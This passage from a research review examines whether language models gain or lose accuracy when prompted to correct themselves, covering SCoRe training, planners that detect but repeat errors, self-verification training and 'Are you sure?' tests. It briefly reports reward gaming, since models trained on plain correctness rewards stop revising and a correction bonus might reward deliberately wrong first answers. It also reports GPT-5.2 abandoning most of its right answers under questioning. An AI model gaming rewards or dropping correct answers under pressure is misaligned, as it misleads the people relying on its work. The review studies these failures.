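Zheng and colleagues' explanation, that stronger models are more over-confident in their revisions, is untested, because none of these studies compares how sure weaker and stronger models are of the errors they report. The best hint in its favour is the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, where only 15% of the answers it rejected were wrong. A model that rejects an answer presumably puts the chance of an error above 15%. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask the model how sure it was, and GPT-5's near-perfect record on valid Blocksworld plans counts against the explanation.

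A direct test on the trips wouldn't be hard to run:

1. Several models of different strength plan the same trips, with the rule for counting travel days stated in every prompt. Each model also gives the probability that its plan is valid.
2. One neutral prompt asks every model whether the plan is valid, with as much room for "yes" as for "no". A model that reports an error gives the probability that the error is real.
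3. The model writes a new plan only if it has rejected the old one, and gives the probability that each of the two plans is valid.
4. An outside checker marks both plans and the reported error.

The confidence questions should go to separate copies of the conversation, so that answering them can't influence the revision. The test should record both the model's stated confidence and, wherever the developer makes them available, the probabilities of the words in its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer, while the word probabilities track whether the answer is right. A model could therefore state 95% confidence when its word probabilities support the answer much less strongly.

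The test then measures two gaps for each model: the gap between its confidence in the errors it reports and the share that are real, and the gap between its confidence in its new plans and the share that are valid. Both need to be calculated separately for correct and wrong first plans. If Zheng and colleagues are correct, at least one of these gaps should be wider in stronger models, and those models should turn a larger share of their correct plans into wrong ones. If the request causes the loss of accuracy, models should often replace a plan even when they rate the new one no more likely to be valid than the old, and far fewer correct plans should become wrong under the neutral prompt than under the original one.

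Sample size is a problem mainly for weak models. At GPT-3.5's accuracy of 7.3%, all 1,600 trips would yield about 117 correct plans, enough to estimate its breaking rate to within about nine percentage points. A stronger model's correct plans also include longer trips, which may be easier to break, so the fairest comparison uses only the trips that both models got right the first time.

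## Experiments that train models to check themselves

Probably few of the models that lost accuracy through self-correction in 2023 and 2024 had been trained to revise their answers. Their losses might reflect a lasting limit of language models, or only a lack of training. One way to find out is to train a model to correct itself, then measure again how often it breaks correct answers and fixes wrong ones.

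In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (September 2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers with a method they call SCoRe. They tested it on 500 competition mathematics problems. Before training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when they prompted it to correct itself and told it that its solution might contain an error. Much of that loss came from how they prompted the model, because the untrained model lost only one point with the *Self-Refine* procedure.

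### Why imitating corrections fails

The obvious approach is to train the model to imitate examples of good corrections. Kumar and colleagues built four sets of such examples from Gemini's own answers. They report the answers that changed from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, as shares of all problems, so the rates below are calculated from their figures.

| Training | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | Breaking rate | Fixing rate |
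|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Successful corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

In the first set, every example showed a wrong answer being corrected, and the model learned to make changes whether or not they were needed. Adding examples of right answers that stay the same prevented most of the damage, but it also made the model less likely to fix wrong answers. In the fifth row, no answer changed between right and wrong.

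Another weakness of imitation is that the examples contain errors the model made before training, but fine-tuning changes which errors it makes. As training on the paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

### Reinforcement learning in two stages

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program rewards those that match an answer key, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model thus practises on the errors it currently makes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct revised answers, the first and revised answers both improved, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model gets the same reward for giving the best possible answer first and repeating it as for making a real correction.

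SCoRe makes that shortcut less attractive in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its revised answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can then earn more only by revising better.
2. Both answers earn a reward, and the revised answer also earns a bonus or a penalty if it changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving aside a small penalty for drifting from the earlier model, the second-stage reward is:

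reward = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

If α is 2, for example, a model scores 2 for keeping a right answer, 3 for fixing a wrong one, 0 for failing to fix a wrong one, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model therefore scores highest by answering wrongly and then correcting itself, which might encourage bad first answers. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

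After training, the model changed 7 of its 300 right answers to wrong ones, compared with 79 of 263 before. It fixed 29 of 200 wrong answers, compared with 23 of 237 before, but that difference could be due to chance. So on these problems the training mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. Its break-even accuracy, above which revision does more harm than good, rose from 24% to 86%.

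Results differed for programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. The breaking rate fell only from 9% to 6%, while the fixing rate rose from 17% to 32%, and the gain from revision grew from 3.0 to 12.2 points. HumanEval has just 164 problems, but the model does seem to have learned something about fixing errors.

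They also trained a version of the mathematics model only to give good single answers. Its first answers were the most accurate of all, at 61.8%, but its accuracy fell by 2.4 points when it was asked to correct itself. Leaving out either the first stage of SCoRe or the bonus in the second stage roughly halved the gain from revision.

The trained model also gained more from revising its answers than from using the same computation to write more of them. Majority voting over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

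Training could therefore reduce the large loss that Gemini 1.5 Flash started with. SCoRe needs an answer key during training but not afterwards, and Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one round of revision.

### Planners that notice errors and repeat them

A planning experiment by Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, December 2024) was less encouraging. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2-7B, on plans from eight planning tasks, including Blocksworld. To teach self-correction, they inserted mistakes into the training plans. Each mistake was an action that belonged later in the plan, followed by a marker meaning "wrong" and then the correct action.

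The training plans had 3 to 16 actions. On new problems of that length, the model was right almost every time with or without the correction examples, so the useful test used plans of 17 to 32 actions. The researchers tried the correction examples in combination with other training methods:

| Other methods used in training | Valid long plans without correction examples | With correction examples |
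|---|---|---|
| Shuffled problem descriptions | 35.0% | 32.6% |
| The same, plus restating the goal and counting the steps left | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| Shuffling, plus stating each action's preconditions and effects | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| All of these | 23.8% | 25.9% |

Accuracy rose in two cases and fell in two. Yet the model trained with all the methods detected inserted errors with 90.5% precision (about nine in ten of the steps it flagged were wrong) and 99.2% recall (it missed fewer than one wrong step in a hundred). Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn conclude that the models recognise mistakes but fail to correct them.

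In the paper's printed example, a planner trained on the correction examples starts with a tower of nine blocks. It correctly takes the blue block off the black one and puts it on the table. The next step should be to move the black block. Instead, the planner twice writes "unstack the blue block from on top of the yellow block" and marks it as wrong each time, so it detects the error but does not correct it.

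After two more impossible moves, though, the planner writes the same step a third time and leaves it unmarked, so it also fails to detect an error. The recall figure probably overstates how well these planners check their own work, because the researchers measured detection on plans with inserted errors of the same kind as in training, and a planner's own errors can look quite different.

Detecting errors and repairing them are separate skills. The models that Samanta and colleagues tested were weaker at detection, while these planners were weaker at repair, at least with inserted errors.

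Training may also need to teach a model how far back to go. The marker in Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn's examples cancels one action, which doesn't help if the mistake came several actions earlier. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) let small models explore partial solutions, used a program to find the branches that failed, and trained the models to return to the last point from which a solution was still possible. On Blocksworld, this solved 13 percentage points more problems than training on correct plans alone. In a maze-like task where a legal move can lead to a dead end, the gain was 72.7 points. The gain may have been smaller on Blocksworld because later moves can undo almost any earlier one. These gains are not purely intrinsic, because during the test software checks that the return point the model chooses is valid and can add a short note on why the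 abandoned branch failed.

### Training only the check

Better answers don't automatically bring better checks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, took three small Qwen2.5 models and trained each in two separate ways. One version earned rewards for solving mathematics problems. The other earned rewards only for judging whether its own solutions were right, on batches that were half right and half wrong. All versions then judged solutions written by another model:

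| Model | Untrained | Trained to answer | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to answer had no effect on the smallest model's checking and made the middle model's checking worse. But it improved the largest model's checking almost as much as training to check did, an exception to which the paper gives little emphasis.

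The models trained to check also became better at solving problems, although training did not reward them for this. Their average score on six tests was within about 1.5 points of that of the models trained to answer, and the 7B version used a quarter as many tokens. They were also better at continuing a solution after GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes into it.

This suggests another reason a stronger model may lose more from self-correction. Training a model only to answer can make its first answers more accurate without improving its ability to check them. The model then has more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones, and it is no better at recognising which are correct. This can happen even if the model hasn't become more confident. But the experiments used small models, and Chen, Wang and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for planning.

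### Checks made while reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often check parts of their work along the way. Nobody has asked for these checks, so the model gets no hint from the conversation that it has made an error. The checks can also catch a mistake before later steps depend on it. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct final answers, which discourages checks that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

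When a model fixes errors while producing its first answer, a later self-correction prompt has fewer errors left to fix. A model can therefore be good at correcting itself and still gain nothing from the prompt.

Researchers study these repairs by inserting an error into a half-finished solution and letting the model continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models this way. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued the calculation with 1.5, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 and corrected itself.

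However, Llama usually failed to recover when its working contained an inserted error, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. R1 is also far larger, but training probably matters as well as size, because QwQ, a reasoning model with less than half as many parameters as Llama, kept 66.4%. QwQ's accuracy dropped to 24.0% when another model had written the start of the solution.

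Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar experiment on three smaller models, using only problems that each model had first answered correctly. These are the shares of altered solutions that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
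| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (reasoning model) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The two ordinary models carried the error through more often on harder tasks, while the reasoning model did so much less often on the two harder sets. A right final answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the error, since the model may have ignored its written working. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the recoveries into those with an explicit correction and those without, but the proportions changed greatly with the wording of the sorting prompt.

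The two studies' results for Gemma 2 on GSM8K differ sharply. Gemma-2-9B went wrong in 3.9% of cases in this study, while the larger Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 12.1% in Silver and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different kinds of inserted error, and Silver and colleagues couldn't be certain that every provider's software let a model continue an altered text properly, so only comparisons within each study deserve much trust.

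Reasoning models also do a lot of unnecessary checking. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in four open reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, roughly half of those comments were rechecks of an earlier result, and 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. The models commented on their reasoning most when solving the easiest of the four problem sets.

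A check that usually confirms a right result can still be worth making. When the researchers interrupted every recheck they detected with a sentence telling the model to move on, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model, while the working became 11–13% shorter. They then interrupted only those rechecks that resembled ones which had rarely found errors in the past. This shortened the working by 8–9%, and average accuracy stayed within a point of where it had been. (The abstract credits the selective method with savings of up to 20.3%, but that figure belongs to the version that interrupts everything. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.)

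So these checks did more good than harm on balance, and their main cost was length.

### Second passes on recent reasoning models

A few recent tests have given an ordinary second pass to models that can reason at length before they answer. Zhang included several small reasoning models, and Stav and colleagues tested two of Google's strongest. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), three leading models answered 200 questions and were then asked "Are you sure?" Most of the rates below are calculated from the published counts or shares.

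| Model | Test | First accuracy | Breaking rate | Fixing rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | +7.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open-ended | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% | +1.4 |
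| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 84.5% | 1.2% | 23% | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 65.5% | 6.9% | 14% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 66.5% | 54% | 9% | −33.0 |

Most of the breaking rates are low, and accuracy rose in seven of the nine rows. The break-even formula predicts Phi-4's small loss on GSM8K, since its rates put the break-even point at about 92% and it started just above that. But roughly half of Phi-4's first solutions hit a length limit before they were finished, so some of the changes may come from a second chance to finish. Lucky guesses may again explain the high breaking rate on Humanity's Last Exam.

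GPT-5.2 is the exception, as it abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers and fixed 6 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from almost the same accuracy and had no net loss, so having more right answers to lose can't explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest of the three on these questions and abandoned only two right answers. GPT-5.2 can run with or without a reasoning phase, and that setting may matter a lot here. The follow-up question itself may also have prompted many of the changes, as a similar one did with Llama3-8B. At least one leading model still tended to abandon right answers at the end of 2025.

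None of these tests involves planning. The closest is *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks that require choosing and ordering software tools. Refinement was highly effective when a model had written a whole plan in advance. It helped less when the model was choosing only its next few actions, and could lead to over-correction. Most of the models also made more errors on whole plans before refinement, which left more to fix. GPT-4o, for example, got 19.5% of the whole plans right and 57.6% of the shorter decisions.

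No published test seems to have given a plain self-correction prompt to a reasoning model released in 2026, on a planning task, and reported how often the model broke correct plans and fixed wrong ones. The closest result on the trip-planning problems is Gemini 2.5 Flash's 13-point gain in *SETS*, which used much more detailed instructions. The loss that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024 applies to the models of that time under one prompt, and it doesn't show whether a current reasoning model would lose accuracy on the same problems.
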